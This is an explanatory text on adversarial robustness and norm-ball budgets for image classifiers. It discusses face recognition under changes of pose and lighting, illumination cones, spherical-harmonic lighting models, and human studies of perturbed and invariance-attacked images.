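Adini and colleagues compared the photographs in 107 representations. Besides the raw grey levels, these included maps of edges, measures of how quickly brightness changes across the image, and the outputs of Gabor filters, which respond to light and dark bands of a particular width and direction. They also took logarithms of some of these. Designers of recognition systems often used such representations to try to reduce the effects of lighting. For example, adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

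They also used five distance measures. The simplest, pointwise distance, is the average absolute difference between corresponding pixels, which is the L1 norm of the difference divided by the number of pixels. The second matched each pixel with the most similar one in a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, to allow for small displacements. The third used Euclidean distance after adjusting one image's overall brightness and contrast to fit the other, and the fourth made that adjustment separately in 16 by 16 pixel blocks. The fifth compared logarithms of the values.

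To score a representation, they counted the men it would cause a simple system to miss. Write A for one photograph of a man, A′ for a photograph of him with one thing changed, and B for another man's photograph taken under the same conditions as A. The first man counts as missed if

distance(A, A′) > distance(A, B)

for at least one of the other 24 men. The miss percentage is the share of the 25 men who are missed, so zero is perfect and 100 is total failure. A second score, the failure rate, is the average share of the other men with whom the system confuses each missed man.

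The main results for the whole face, without the hair, were:

| Change | Miss percentage, raw grey levels | Other representations |
|---|---|---|
| Light from the opposite side | 100 | 20 at best, above 50 for most |
| Camera moved by 34 degrees | 100 | above 50 for all |
| Smile | 0 | often worse, 34 in one case |
| Drastic expression | 60 | often worse |

With 25 men, the exact percentages should be multiples of 4, so a figure such as 34 must be approximate.

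Measured by pixel distance on raw grey levels, two views of one man, 34 degrees apart, always differed by more than photographs of two different men taken under the same conditions. Changing the lighting also gave a failure rate of 100 per cent, so the system confused every man with all 24 others.

The smile caused no misses because most of the face barely changed. The miss rate for a smile rose to 60% when Adini and colleagues compared only the lower part of the face, and to 30% when they compared only the eyes. Averaging over the whole face dilutes a local change, whereas a new viewpoint or light direction affects nearly the whole face.

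*On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, by Ho and Kriegman, illustrates the lighting result in L2 with eight photographs taken from the same viewpoint. Four show one person under different lights, and the other four show four people under the same light. Every pair of photographs of different people is closer in L2 than any pair of the one person. Ho and Kriegman chose these images to make a point, so the controlled study is much better evidence of how often this happens.

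### What this means for a norm ball

No radius works for a system that identifies people in these photographs. If a ball around one man's standard photograph is large enough to include the view of him from 34 degrees to the side, it also includes another man's standard photograph.

An L-infinity ball of the usual size excludes both the turned face and the stranger's. Two people's eyes and mouths are almost certain to differ in position by more than a twentieth of a pixel, so even well-aligned photographs of them will normally be outside the ball.

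A turn of 34 degrees is also a fairly large change of angle. In the model of a head, it moves the nose tip by 56 pixels, compared with 8.7 for a turn of 5 degrees. Adini and colleagues tried a turn of 17 degrees as a preliminary check. The miss percentage fell to 8, or two men out of 25, and the system confused each of them with only one or two others. Moving the lamp from the left to the centre, instead of all the way to the right, also gave 8. But these figures are for the best representations, so they don't show how raw pixel distance would do at 17 degrees, or whether a face turned by 5 degrees is further from the original than a stranger's face is.

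The men looked fairly similar, with no glasses or facial hair to tell them apart, which reduced the distances between them and made misses more likely. The small number of faces had the opposite effect, because one closer stranger is enough for a miss and there were only 24 strangers. The single camera set-up also limits the result, because the camera and lights moved only sideways, at a fixed height.

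Adini and colleagues concluded that a system comparing raw grey levels would fail to recognise any of the 25 men after the 34-degree turn. The miss percentage does not quite measure this. If a system compares a turned photograph with a file of frontal ones, every stored face differs in pose from the new one, so the right man could still be the closest match. The study's result applies directly to a file of mixed poses, in which the right man appears in a different pose from the new photograph and a stranger appears in the same pose.

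### Better representations and human viewers

Filters that responded to horizontal features handled changes in lighting best. Adini and colleagues suggest that this is because eyebrows, eyes and mouths are mostly horizontal, and their edges come from differences in colour, which remain when the light moves. Even with the best filter, distance measure and part of the face, the system missed five of the 25 men, and it confused each of them with more than 40 per cent of the others. For the 34-degree turn, the miss percentage was above 50 with every representation.

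But a horizontal filter of the same general kind raised the miss percentage for a smile from 0 to 34. Discarding variation in lighting can make other variations relatively larger, or remove some of the evidence that distinguishes one person from another.

*Face Recognition* (Moses, Adini and Ullman, 1994), an earlier conference version, reported that even the best representations missed up to 30 per cent of faces. Its abstract describes the differences between images of one face due to lighting and viewing direction as "almost always larger" than those due to a change of identity. That wording covers the representations as a group, while the later paper found no exceptions for raw grey levels.

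People do far better. Adini and colleagues report human accuracy above 97 per cent on photographs from the same database, citing experiments in *Generalization to Novel Images in Upright and Inverted Faces* (Moses, Ullman and Edelman, 1994). Eight people learned to distinguish three men using one photograph of each, taken from 17 degrees to one side with the light on the left. They then saw each man from five angles under four kinds of lighting, for 0.6 seconds at a time, and chose which of the three he was. The farthest angle was 34 degrees to the other side, 51 degrees from the learned view.

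In the first session with each set of faces, participants were right 97.3 per cent of the time. They were right 97.0 per cent of the time for new viewpoints under the old lighting, and 97.8 per cent for new lighting from the old viewpoint. The task was easier than telling 25 men apart, since someone guessing would be right a third of the time. Moses and colleagues also dropped one participant who did poorly overall, and sessions in which people could not reliably recognise the photographs they had learned. These differences make the comparison with the 107 representations uneven, though the gap is large.

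In a second part of the experiment, all the photographs were upside down. Accuracy on the original views hardly changed, at 98.6 per cent compared with 99.1 for upright photographs, but it fell to 86.5 per cent for new viewpoints and 90.1 per cent for new lighting. Turning two images upside down rearranges their pixels in the same way, so every L_p distance between them stays the same and cannot explain why people did better with upright faces. Moses and colleagues concluded that people use knowledge of upright faces in general. The participants had seen only one view of each man, which is not enough to build a full model of his head.

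### Learning features instead of comparing pixels

Modern recognition systems learn similar general knowledge from large collections of labelled photographs. A system finds the face, aligns it, and passes it through a neural network that produces a list of numbers, often 512, called an embedding. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system compares their embeddings instead of their pixels and accepts the match if the embeddings are similar enough.

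Training aims to bring embeddings of the same person together and keep those of different people apart. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describe two main ways of doing this. One uses three photographs at a time: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and m is a fixed margin, training pushes the network towards

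distance(f(a), f(p)) + m < distance(f(a), f(n))

In Adini and colleagues' experiment, photographs of the same person were often farther apart in pixel space than photographs of different people. A face-recognition network is trained with labels that mark which photographs show the same person, regardless of that distance. If the training set includes enough people at enough angles, the network can learn features that change little when the head turns and apply them to people it has never seen.

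The other method treats each person in the training set as a category. ArcFace, a widely used version, gives each person a direction in the space of embeddings and measures the angle between that direction and the embedding of each photograph. During training it adds a margin to the angle for the correct person, so the network has to bring the embedding closer to that person's direction than correct classification alone would require. After training, the system discards the categories and keeps the embeddings.

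Mesec and Jović (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, trained a ResNet-50 network in this way on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. They tested it on 137 people from Multi-PIE, a collection of photographs taken from many angles in controlled conditions. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each system's first choice was the right person. Light CNN is an earlier network, and FFWM generates a frontal view of the face before extracting features.

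| System | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light CNN | 98.6 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 62.1 | 24.2 | 5.5 |
| FFWM | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 with added profiles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 78.6 |

ResNet-50 made no errors up to 45 degrees, although the raw-pixel comparison had failed completely at 34. The two experiments differ in design, but learned features clearly work at angles where pixel distance fails. Recognition is still difficult near full profile, where half the face is hidden. Mesec and Jović trained a second network to turn frontal faces into profiles and used it on about a fifth of the training photographs, which raised accuracy at 90 degrees from 70.0 to 78.6 per cent.

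FFWM does best at 90 degrees in the table, but it lowered accuracy on another test, CFP-FP. In that test, a model must decide whether two celebrity photographs, one frontal and one in profile, show the same person. The head angles in a pair differ by 69 degrees on average, and guessing would be right half the time. ResNet-50 scored 97.9 per cent on the original photographs and 85.2 per cent when FFWM first turned the faces to the front. Mesec and Jović suspect that FFWM had adapted too closely to Multi-PIE, which supplied its training images.

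The best CFP-FP result that Kim and colleagues list is 99.32 per cent. General-purpose models had not reached this level in 2025. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked openly available models that accept both images and text whether two photographs showed the same person. The best model was right on 86.93 per cent of the frontal-to-profile pairs, while many others did little better than guessing. A specialised recognition network scored 98.27 per cent on the same pairs and 99.99 per cent on pairs of frontal photographs, so even for a strong system the profile view caused most of the errors.

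By 2026, the best systems could sometimes match a full profile in a very large collection. Patrick Grother works at NIST, the US standards agency, which regularly tests face recognition. In *Face Recognition*, a June presentation, Grother (2026) described adding a personal portrait from 2004 to a collection of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. A 2014 photograph with the head turned 90 degrees returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. In a similar demonstration with algorithms from about 2023, the successful examples included sideways turns of up to 60 degrees. These are selected photographs of one person, so they don't provide an error rate.

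NIST's ongoing test of algorithms that judge whether two face photographs match has a separate category for faces turned at least 45 degrees. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a new algorithm from the company ROC ranked fourth and fifth in two other categories but 14th in this one, its lowest placing.

Grother's presentation also sets out a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition should work reliably. It allows the head to turn only 5 degrees to either side. As the angle grows, systems more often fail to match two photographs of the same person and more often match photographs of different people.

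## What a change of lighting does to the pixels

Lighting can change a picture while the camera and the object stay still. Turning up a lamp brightens everything it reaches, and moving the lamp brightens some surfaces while darkening others. Either change can easily take an image out of both norm balls. But images under different lighting form a much simpler set in pixel space than images from different viewpoints.

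### Exposure

Suppose the reference image is a uniform mid-grey, with all 150,528 numbers at 0.5. A 10 per cent brighter exposure raises every number to 0.55. The L-infinity change is 0.05, about three times the budget of 4/255, and the L2 change is 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4, more than six times the budget of 3. The L-infinity budget allows about 3 per cent more brightness and the L2 budget about 1.5 per cent. Many cameras adjust exposure in steps of a third of a stop, or 26 per cent, so one step brighter would raise every number by 0.13, about eight times the L-infinity budget.

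These figures are for pixel values proportional to light. Most image files instead store roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. In such a file, 10 per cent more light raises a stored value of 0.5 to only 0.522. The L-infinity budget then allows about 7 per cent more light, and the L2 budget about 3.4 per cent. A change of a third of a stop still takes the image out of both balls. The calculations below use values proportional to light.

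A longer exposure multiplies every pixel value in a photograph by the same factor, so the bright pixels change most. Dividing each value by the image's mean undoes this exactly, unless some pixels have reached white and lost their detail. A common alternative is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which also removes any constant added to every pixel, such as a thin, even haze. *Normalization Layers*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of (20, 40, 60, 80) and (102, 104, 106, 108), which become the same four numbers.

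The step that programmers call normalisation often leaves differences in lighting in place. In an example notebook, Raschka standardises images using the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set. This shifts and rescales a dark exposure and a bright one in the same way, so the difference between them remains.

If a classifier divides each image by its own mean, it gives the same answer at every exposure that avoids clipping, including those that move the image far outside the ball. A test inside the ball does not measure this wider robustness. The division also discards overall brightness, which some tasks need, such as telling day from night, and it does not correct for changes in colour. If a warmer lamp raises the red values of the grey image by 10 per cent and lowers the blue ones by 10 per cent, the mean stays the same but the L2 change is 15.8. Normalising each channel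 separately would remove this change.

### Moving the lamp

The usual starting point for shading is a matte surface, which scatters light equally in all directions and so looks equally bright from every angle. Its pixel value is

value = ρ × max(n · s, 0)

where ρ is the reflectance, the share of light that the surface sends back. The normal n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface. The arrow s points towards the lamp, and its length is the lamp's strength. The product n · s is the strength times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so a surface is brightest when it faces the lamp. When it faces away, the product is negative and the value is zero.

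In this example, the ridge of a folded card points at the camera. Each half of the card fills half of the reference image and has a reflectance of 0.8. The normals of the two halves point 45 degrees to the left and right of the line of sight. A distant lamp of strength 1 lights the card. The table shows what happens to the pixels as the lamp moves to the right, with changes measured from the straight-ahead position.

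| Lamp position | Left half | Right half | L-infinity change | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 degrees to the right | 0.459 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 38 |
| 45 degrees to the right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 168 |

Moving the lamp by 10 degrees changes the image by almost seven times the L-infinity budget and nearly 13 times the L2 budget. Normalising brightness doesn't help, because one half brightens about as much as the other darkens. Rescaling the image to its original mean still leaves each half 0.1 away from its old value, and the L2 change rises slightly to 38.7.

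Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998) point out in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object under All Possible Illumination Conditions?* that normalisation can handle all lighting variation only if the object is flat. A flat matte surface has the same normal at every point, so moving a distant lamp multiplies all its pixel values by the same factor.

Still, moving a lamp by a small angle changes the pixels less than turning a camera by the same angle. For the card, the L2 budget allows a lamp movement of about 0.8 degrees and the L-infinity budget about 1.6 degrees. For any matte object that casts no shadow on itself, a lamp of strength 1 or less can move by at least 0.9 degrees without exceeding the L-infinity budget, because no pixel value can change by more than the tip of s moves, which is about 0.0175 per degree. The ideal edge in the camera example reached the same L-infinity budget after 0.0075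 degrees. Shading changes at most in proportion to the lamp's movement, so it does not follow the square-root law that makes tiny camera movements produce such large pixel-space distances.

### The illumination cone

If a camera photographs a scene under each of two lamps and then under both, the third image is the sum of the first two. Doubling a lamp's strength doubles its contribution.

Belhumeur and Kriegman used this to describe all the images of an object from one viewpoint. If x₁ and x₂ are any two of these images, and a and b are any numbers that are zero or more, then ax₁ + bx₂ is also an image of the object, with the lamps from x₁ at a times their strength and the lamps from x₂ at b times theirs. The images therefore form a convex cone, which they called the illumination cone. It is a cone because scaling an image up or down keeps it in the set, and it is convex because the straight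 line between any two members stays in the set.

The folded card has a simple cone. A distant lamp 45 degrees to the right lights only the right half, and one 45 degrees to the left lights only the left half. Adjusting the strengths of the two lamps can give the halves any two brightness values. The cone therefore consists of all images in which each half is uniform, so it has two dimensions, while pixel space has 150,528.

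The proof does not depend on the object's shape or on how it reflects light, and Belhumeur and Kriegman call the general result "in some sense trivial". They prove more about convex matte objects, where no part casts a shadow on another. The cone of such an object has as many dimensions as the object has distinct surface normals. For an image with n pixels, that is one for a flat object, roughly √n for a cylinder and n for a sphere. A finite set of images generates the whole cone, and as few as three photographs under different lamps can determine it, even if the lamps' positions are unknown. If the visible surface faces in every direction towards the camera, five photographs may be needed, because each point must be lit in at least three of them.

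To try this on a real face, Belhumeur and Kriegman took six photographs with little shadow and used them to compute new images of the face lit by up to three lamps. Some of the new images had strong shadows that were missing from the originals, such as a sharp one along the ridge of the nose.

The finite list is usually too long to use, because with m distinct normals it can contain m(m − 1) images. For a typical image of 200 by 200 pixels, Ho and Kriegman estimate that the list would contain about 1.6 billion images and take 64,000 gigabytes to store.

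The cone also depends on the camera. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Guaranteed Illumination Models for Non-Convex Objects*, assume that the sensor responds in proportion to light, and note that this ignores saturation and rounding to whole brightness levels. A photograph with overexposed highlights can therefore lie outside the cone. Ordinary image files store brightness raised to the power 1/2.2, which also breaks the addition rule, so a program must undo this before adding two photographs.

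### Nine dimensions

A sphere's illumination cone can have as many dimensions as the image has pixels, but Belhumeur and Kriegman conjectured that illumination cones are "flat", with most of their volume near a space of few dimensions. They computed the images that generate the cones of a box corner and a tennis ball, and measured how far these images spread in different directions of pixel space. For the box corner, which has three faces, the spread dropped sharply after the third direction. For both objects, their measure of spread fell at least a hundredfold within the first fifteen directions.

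Basri and Jacobs explained this in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* (2003), and Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan independently derived the same result. Each point on a matte surface adds up the light from half of all directions, which blurs the lighting, so two small lamps close together light the surface almost exactly as one lamp between them would.

Spherical harmonics are patterns on a sphere that can be added to describe any distribution of light by direction, much as sine waves can be added to describe a sound. Degree 0 has one pattern, an even glow from all sides. Degree 1 has three, each positive on one side and negative on the other, and degree 2 has five finer ones. A matte surface multiplies the patterns of degrees 0, 1 and 2 by π, 2π/3 and π/4. It removes degree 3 and every higher odd degree, and greatly weakens the higher even degrees.

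Keeping only degrees 0 to 2 leaves 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 patterns. Each corresponds to a basis image, and a weighted sum of the nine approximates the object under any distant lighting. If the normal at a pixel is (n_x, n_y, n_z), the values of the nine basis images there are, up to constant factors, ρ multiplied by

1, n_x, n_y, n_z, n_x n_y, n_x n_z, n_y n_z, n_x² − n_y², 3n_z² − 1

Most of these nine images have negative values at some pixels, so they are not possible photographs, but weighted sums of them can be. If lamps can differ in colour, each colour channel needs its own nine weights, or 27 in all.

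For a white sphere under one distant lamp, degree 0 accounts for 37.5 per cent of the total squared brightness, degree 1 for 50 per cent and degree 2 for 11.7 per cent, which add up to 99.2 per cent. Frolova, Simakov and Basri proved in *Accuracy of Spherical Harmonic Approximations* (2004) that an approximation using these three degrees is on average at least this accurate for any convex matte object, whatever its colouring, if the lamp is equally likely to be in any direction. In their simulations, the average accuracy for a face was about 99.7 per cent. The average accuracy is no lower with several lamps in random directions than with one, but for particular lamp positions the error can be arbitrarily large.

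The accuracy of 99.2 per cent refers to squared values, so the remaining 0.8 per cent corresponds to an L2 error of about 9 per cent of the image's length, its distance from black. An image as bright overall as the uniform grey one has a length of 194, so the error is about 17, almost six times the budget of 3. Although the nine-dimensional space lies close to the cone relative to the cone's size, the gap between them is large relative to a norm ball.

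Fewer than nine directions can be enough when the camera stays in one place, because the image includes only the parts of the surface whose normals face the camera. In *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, Ramamoorthi (2002) calculated that the first five directions account for 42, 33, 16, 3.5 and 2.1 per cent of the image variance for a face, or 97 per cent in total. The first three correspond roughly to light from the front, from the side, and from above or below. In an earlier experiment with photographs of a real face, the first five directions accounted for 94 per cent.

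### Shadows, gloss and nearby lamps

The nine-dimensional result, unlike the cone result, assumes that the object is matte and convex and that the lamps are far away. Without these conditions, the images still form a convex cone because light adds, but nine basis images may approximate them badly.

The nine patterns account for the shadow on the side of an object that faces away from the lamp. Shadows that one part casts on another are harder to account for, because moving the lamp slightly can switch a point from fully lit to dark. Zhang and colleagues describe the nine-dimensional approximation as ineffective for objects with such shadows in general. Faces are a fairly mild case because foreheads and cheeks are smooth and nearly convex.

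Moving a lamp also moves the edges of cast shadows, and moving edges caused the large pixel changes under a change of viewpoint. Suppose a nose stands 2.5 centimetres out from the cheek, and a lamp 45 degrees to the side casts its shadow 2.5 centimetres across the cheek. At 10 pixels to the centimetre, moving the lamp another degree to the side lengthens the shadow by 0.9 pixels. If the edge is sharp, has a contrast of 0.3 and stays within one column of pixels, the largest change in any pixel value is about 0.27, or 17 times the L-infinity budget. Along 40 pixels of edge, the L2 change is 2.9, just within the budget of 3 before counting any change in shading. A large lamp or an overcast sky would soften the edge and reduce the L-infinity change.

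Gloss causes a different problem, because a shiny surface reflects much of the light in one direction, as a mirror does, and so preserves detail in the lighting that a matte surface would blur. Belhumeur and Kriegman observe that a perfect mirror, the extreme case, can produce any image, depending on what surrounds it. Ordinary objects are less of a problem. Ho and Kriegman report an experiment in which three to seven basis images were enough for objects with highlights and small cast shadows. They also found that three directions held more than 97 per cent of the squared brightness in 45 photographs of a real face, each lit by a different lamp, so oily skin is apparently close enough to matte for this purpose.

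A nearby lamp shines on different parts of an object from different directions, and it lights the nearest parts more strongly. Frolova and colleagues modelled this with a lamp near a sphere. When the lamp almost touched the sphere, the accuracy of the nine-dimensional approximation was close to zero. It passed 99 per cent once the gap between lamp and surface reached 13 times the sphere's radius. That gap is about two metres for a sphere with a radius of 15 centimetres, the approximate size they used for a face. Adding the seven patterns of degree 3, which do contribute under nearby light, cut the gap needed for this accuracy to twice the radius.

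A face was also measured under lamps in 15 positions, at several distances. The table gives the percentage of squared brightness that each approximation captured.

| Lamp distance | 1 basis image | 4 basis images | 9 basis images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 77.6 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| 50 cm | 84.8 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| 100 cm | 89.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| 120 cm | 92.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |

The error for the face was much lower at 20 centimetres than the sphere model suggests for a very close lamp, and higher at 120 centimetres than the theory for distant lamps predicts. Some of the remaining error may come from cast shadows and shiny skin rather than the lamp's distance.

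### A flat cone and a round ball

If the camera stays still and only the lamps change, averaging two photographs gives a valid photograph of the scene with both sets of lamps at half strength. Averaging photographs from two different viewpoints gives a double exposure. The images of a scene under different lighting therefore form a convex set, as a norm ball does, so in this respect a norm ball suits changes of lighting better than changes of viewpoint.

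The views of a rigid object under fixed lighting form a set of at most six dimensions, while its illumination cone can have thousands. The cone is still flat enough for a few basis images to describe most of it, whereas the set of views bends constantly through pixel space. If both viewpoint and lighting can change, each viewpoint has its own cone, and Belhumeur and Kriegman left open whether a simple rule connects these cones. In *From Few to Many*, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman later used cones to recognise faces under changes in both viewpoint and lighting. According to Ho and Kriegman, the method can assign a separate cone to each pose and compare a new photograph with all of them.

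A norm ball fits the cone poorly because it extends equally far in every direction. Moving the lamp 45 degrees to the side of the folded card changes the image by 168 in L2. A ball of that radius would also allow every number in the image to change by 0.43 in any pattern, which is enough to draw a completely different picture over the card. A ball of radius 3 avoids this but covers less than a degree of lamp movement, and most of the changes it allows are ones no lamp could produce. A random change of size 3 in the reference image typically has a component of only about 0.02 along the nine lighting directions. Liu and colleagues varied lighting and shape enough to change their images by about 0.82 in L-infinity, 52 times the budget, and the images stayed fairly realistic.

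L2 distance still works if a program measures to the right set. Adini and colleagues found that two photographs of one face under different lamps can be further apart than photographs of two people. Yet each photograph can lie close to the cone of the right face. Belhumeur and Kriegman had earlier recognised faces by their L2 distance to a three-dimensional space for each person. Their method made no errors when the lighting varied moderately, but did worse as shadows grew. They expected that measuring distance to the full cone would solve this.

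Zhang and colleagues turned that idea into a test with a guarantee. They divide the L2 distance from an image to the cone by the image's length, which gives the sine of an angle, and accept the image if the angle is small enough. Brightening the whole image doesn't change the angle. They build the cone from images of the object lit by one lamp at a time, and prove that a number of images proportional to 1/(α⁴ε⁴) is enough for a matte object of any shape, even one that casts shadows on itself. Here ε is the permitted error in the cone and α is the amount of even background light relative to the directional light, so halving either one multiplies the number of images by 16.

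The background light matters because the full illumination cone includes images in which nobody could recognise the object. With every lamp off, all objects look black, so every object's cone contains the same black image. Other images in the cone show only a few bright pixels. Not every change within the cone preserves meaning, so we can require a classifier to keep its answer only where there is enough light to see the object.

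One photograph is also not enough to determine an object's cone without assumptions about the object's shape. Ho and Kriegman explain a proof that for any two images, even of different people, some matte surface could have produced both under two different lamps. At each pixel, the two brightness values give two equations, but the surface's reflectance and direction involve three unknowns, which leaves enough freedom to fit a continuous surface. Their example is a photograph of Marilyn Monroe and one of Cary Grant. A surface that could produce both is unlikely to look like a face, so a program restricted to face-shaped surfaces can usually rule it out. A third photograph also generally removes the ambiguity.

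## What a norm ball contains

A norm ball limits how large a change can be, but not what the change looks like. Most of the images inside it are copies of the original with faint noise. It also contains blends of different pictures, and sometimes images that people would label differently.

### Mostly noise

The L2 ball around the reference image extends by 3 in every direction, and pixel space has 150,528 independent directions. A camera has six parameters, so very small camera movements change the image along at most six independent directions.

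Suppose a program picks a change of size 3 at random. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along 150,528 directions at right angles to each other. No direction is special, so each contributes the same amount on average, and the share that falls in any six fixed directions is

6 / 150,528 ≈ 0.00004

The part of the change along the six camera directions therefore has a typical length of 3 × √0.00004 ≈ 0.019. For the ideal edge, turning the camera by about 0.0005 degrees changes the image by that much. Random points in the L-infinity box have the same average share along these directions. Because the image manifold bends, six directions approximate only tiny camera movements well, but adding 1,000 more would still leave the share below 1 per cent.

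A random member of the L2 ball also lies very close to its surface. Volume in 150,528 dimensions grows as the radius to the power 150,528, so the points within 99.9 per cent of the radius make up less than one part in 10^65 of the ball. A typical member changes each number by about 2/255, in no particular pattern. People can ignore much stronger noise. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimated that, for images of the same size as the reference image, people still recognise objects reliably after random changes of up to 30 in L2.

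An attacker, however, chooses changes deliberately. A random change of size 3 typically has a component of only 3/388 ≈ 0.008 along any given direction, while an algorithm that knows which direction matters can make the entire change along it. Counting dimensions therefore describes a typical image in the ball, but does not establish whether the ball contains rare images with a different meaning.

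### Double exposures

Every norm ball is convex, which follows from the triangle inequality. If images a and b both lie within ε of x, then for any t between 0 and 1

‖(1 − t)a + tb − x‖ ≤ (1 − t)‖a − x‖ + t‖b − x‖ ≤ ε

At t = 1/2, the blend is a double exposure. For the ideal edge, blending the original view with the view after a 1-degree turn gives two weak edges 4.2 pixels apart. The real view after a half-degree turn has one strong edge between those positions.

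| Image | L2 distance from the original | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| Double exposure of the 0-degree and 1-degree views | 8.9 | 0.25 |
| Real view after 0.5 degrees | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Real view after 1 degree | 17.7 | 0.5 |

A ball with an L2 radius of 10 includes the double exposure but neither of the real views. Any ball large enough to include the half-degree view also includes the double exposure, which is closer to the original.

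A norm ball is also symmetric about its centre, so if it contains a change, it contains the opposite change too. The double exposure brightens a strip beside the edge from 0.25 to 0.5. The opposite change darkens the strip to 0, which draws a black line next to the edge. Turning the camera the other way would instead move the edge in the other direction.

If the head turns 5 degrees between the two views, their double exposure has two faint noses almost 9 pixels apart. No photograph of the head could look like this. But the double exposure still shows only one person, so requiring a classifier to name that person does little harm, whereas a blend of two different people has no single correct name.

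### Choosing a budget

In the face photographs that Adini and colleagues took, a norm ball around a photograph of one man that is large enough to include his side view also includes another man's frontal photograph. A classifier that is robust throughout that ball must therefore give both men the same name. A ball small enough to exclude the other man's photograph also excludes the side view.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this dilemma in general terms. They call a distance aligned with a task if

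distance(x, x₁) < distance(x, x₂)

whenever x₁ has the same correct label as x and x₂ has a different one. If a distance is not aligned, then for at least one image no budget can include every image with the same label and exclude every image with a different one.

They also proved that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance and one labelled example of each category, a program could label any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, because that example would always come from the right category.

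This proof uses a very strict definition of an aligned distance, which must put every picture of a dog closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. A user of norm balls needs only that no image within a modest radius has a different label. Sharif and colleagues suggest choosing a separate radius for each image, but note that this would need a reliable automatic method or a human judge. Even then, it would only keep images with a different label out of the ball, not add the missing camera views.

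Training data rarely show whether a norm ball contains images that people would label differently from the image at its center. If two training images with different labels were less than 6 apart in L2, their midpoint would lie in both balls of radius 3, and adversarial training would require the network to give it both labels. But Gaziv and colleagues found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a network can fit every training image and its ball without contradiction. To find images in a ball that people would label differently, researchers have to construct candidates and show them to people.

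### Asking people for the label

Sharif and colleagues tested how people label altered images in three studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Some saw unaltered images, and others saw images altered to fool a network but not people. The rest saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well.

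For the L0 study, a team member edited handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 grey-scale images, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the other two studies, an algorithm altered CIFAR-10 photographs, keeping the structural similarity score (SSIM) high for images meant to fool only the network and low for those meant to mislead people too. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

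| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L2 study, both kinds of altered image were at a distance of exactly 6 from their originals, but accuracy on the two kinds differed by 32 percentage points.

The digits and the photographs seem to have misled people in different ways. Participants rated their confidence in the edited digits at 4.19 out of 5 on average, so they apparently saw a clear but different digit. Their ratings fell to about 3 for the misleading photographs, which suggests that many of them were hard to make out. The budgets for photographs were also larger than is usual today. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the RobustBench budget for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is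 about three times the usual 8/255.

### Invariance attacks

An invariance-based adversarial example is the reverse of an ordinary one: its correct label changes, but the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built such examples from MNIST digits without using the network under attack. To turn an 8 into another digit, their L0 algorithm takes these steps:

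1. It shifts, rotates, shears and resizes training images of other digits, and finds the one closest to the 8.
2. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters.
3. It tries each combination of clusters as a change to the 8, and uses a generator, a learned model that produces images, to choose the result that looks most like a real digit.

The chosen changes affected 26 pixels on average. The simpler L-infinity version moves every pixel towards the other digit by up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues, a team that includes all the same researchers, added a budget of 0.4 and had one member alter 50 digits by hand within the budgets. Forty people labelled the results, which were mixed with unaltered digits.

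| Change | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures of 55 and 21 per cent are apparently based on the most common answer for each image. Jacobsen and colleagues also counted the images for which at least 70 per cent of viewers agreed on a new digit, and found 48 out of 100 for L0 and 14 for L-infinity. Tramèr and colleagues say the 55 per cent figure uses the 70 per cent threshold, but their groups then add up to 107 images out of 100.

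The clearest result comes from a network proven to keep the correct answer on 87 per cent of MNIST test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 per cent. On the digits altered by hand, its agreement with people fell to 12 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same, and that answer is wrong when the alteration has turned the image into a different digit.

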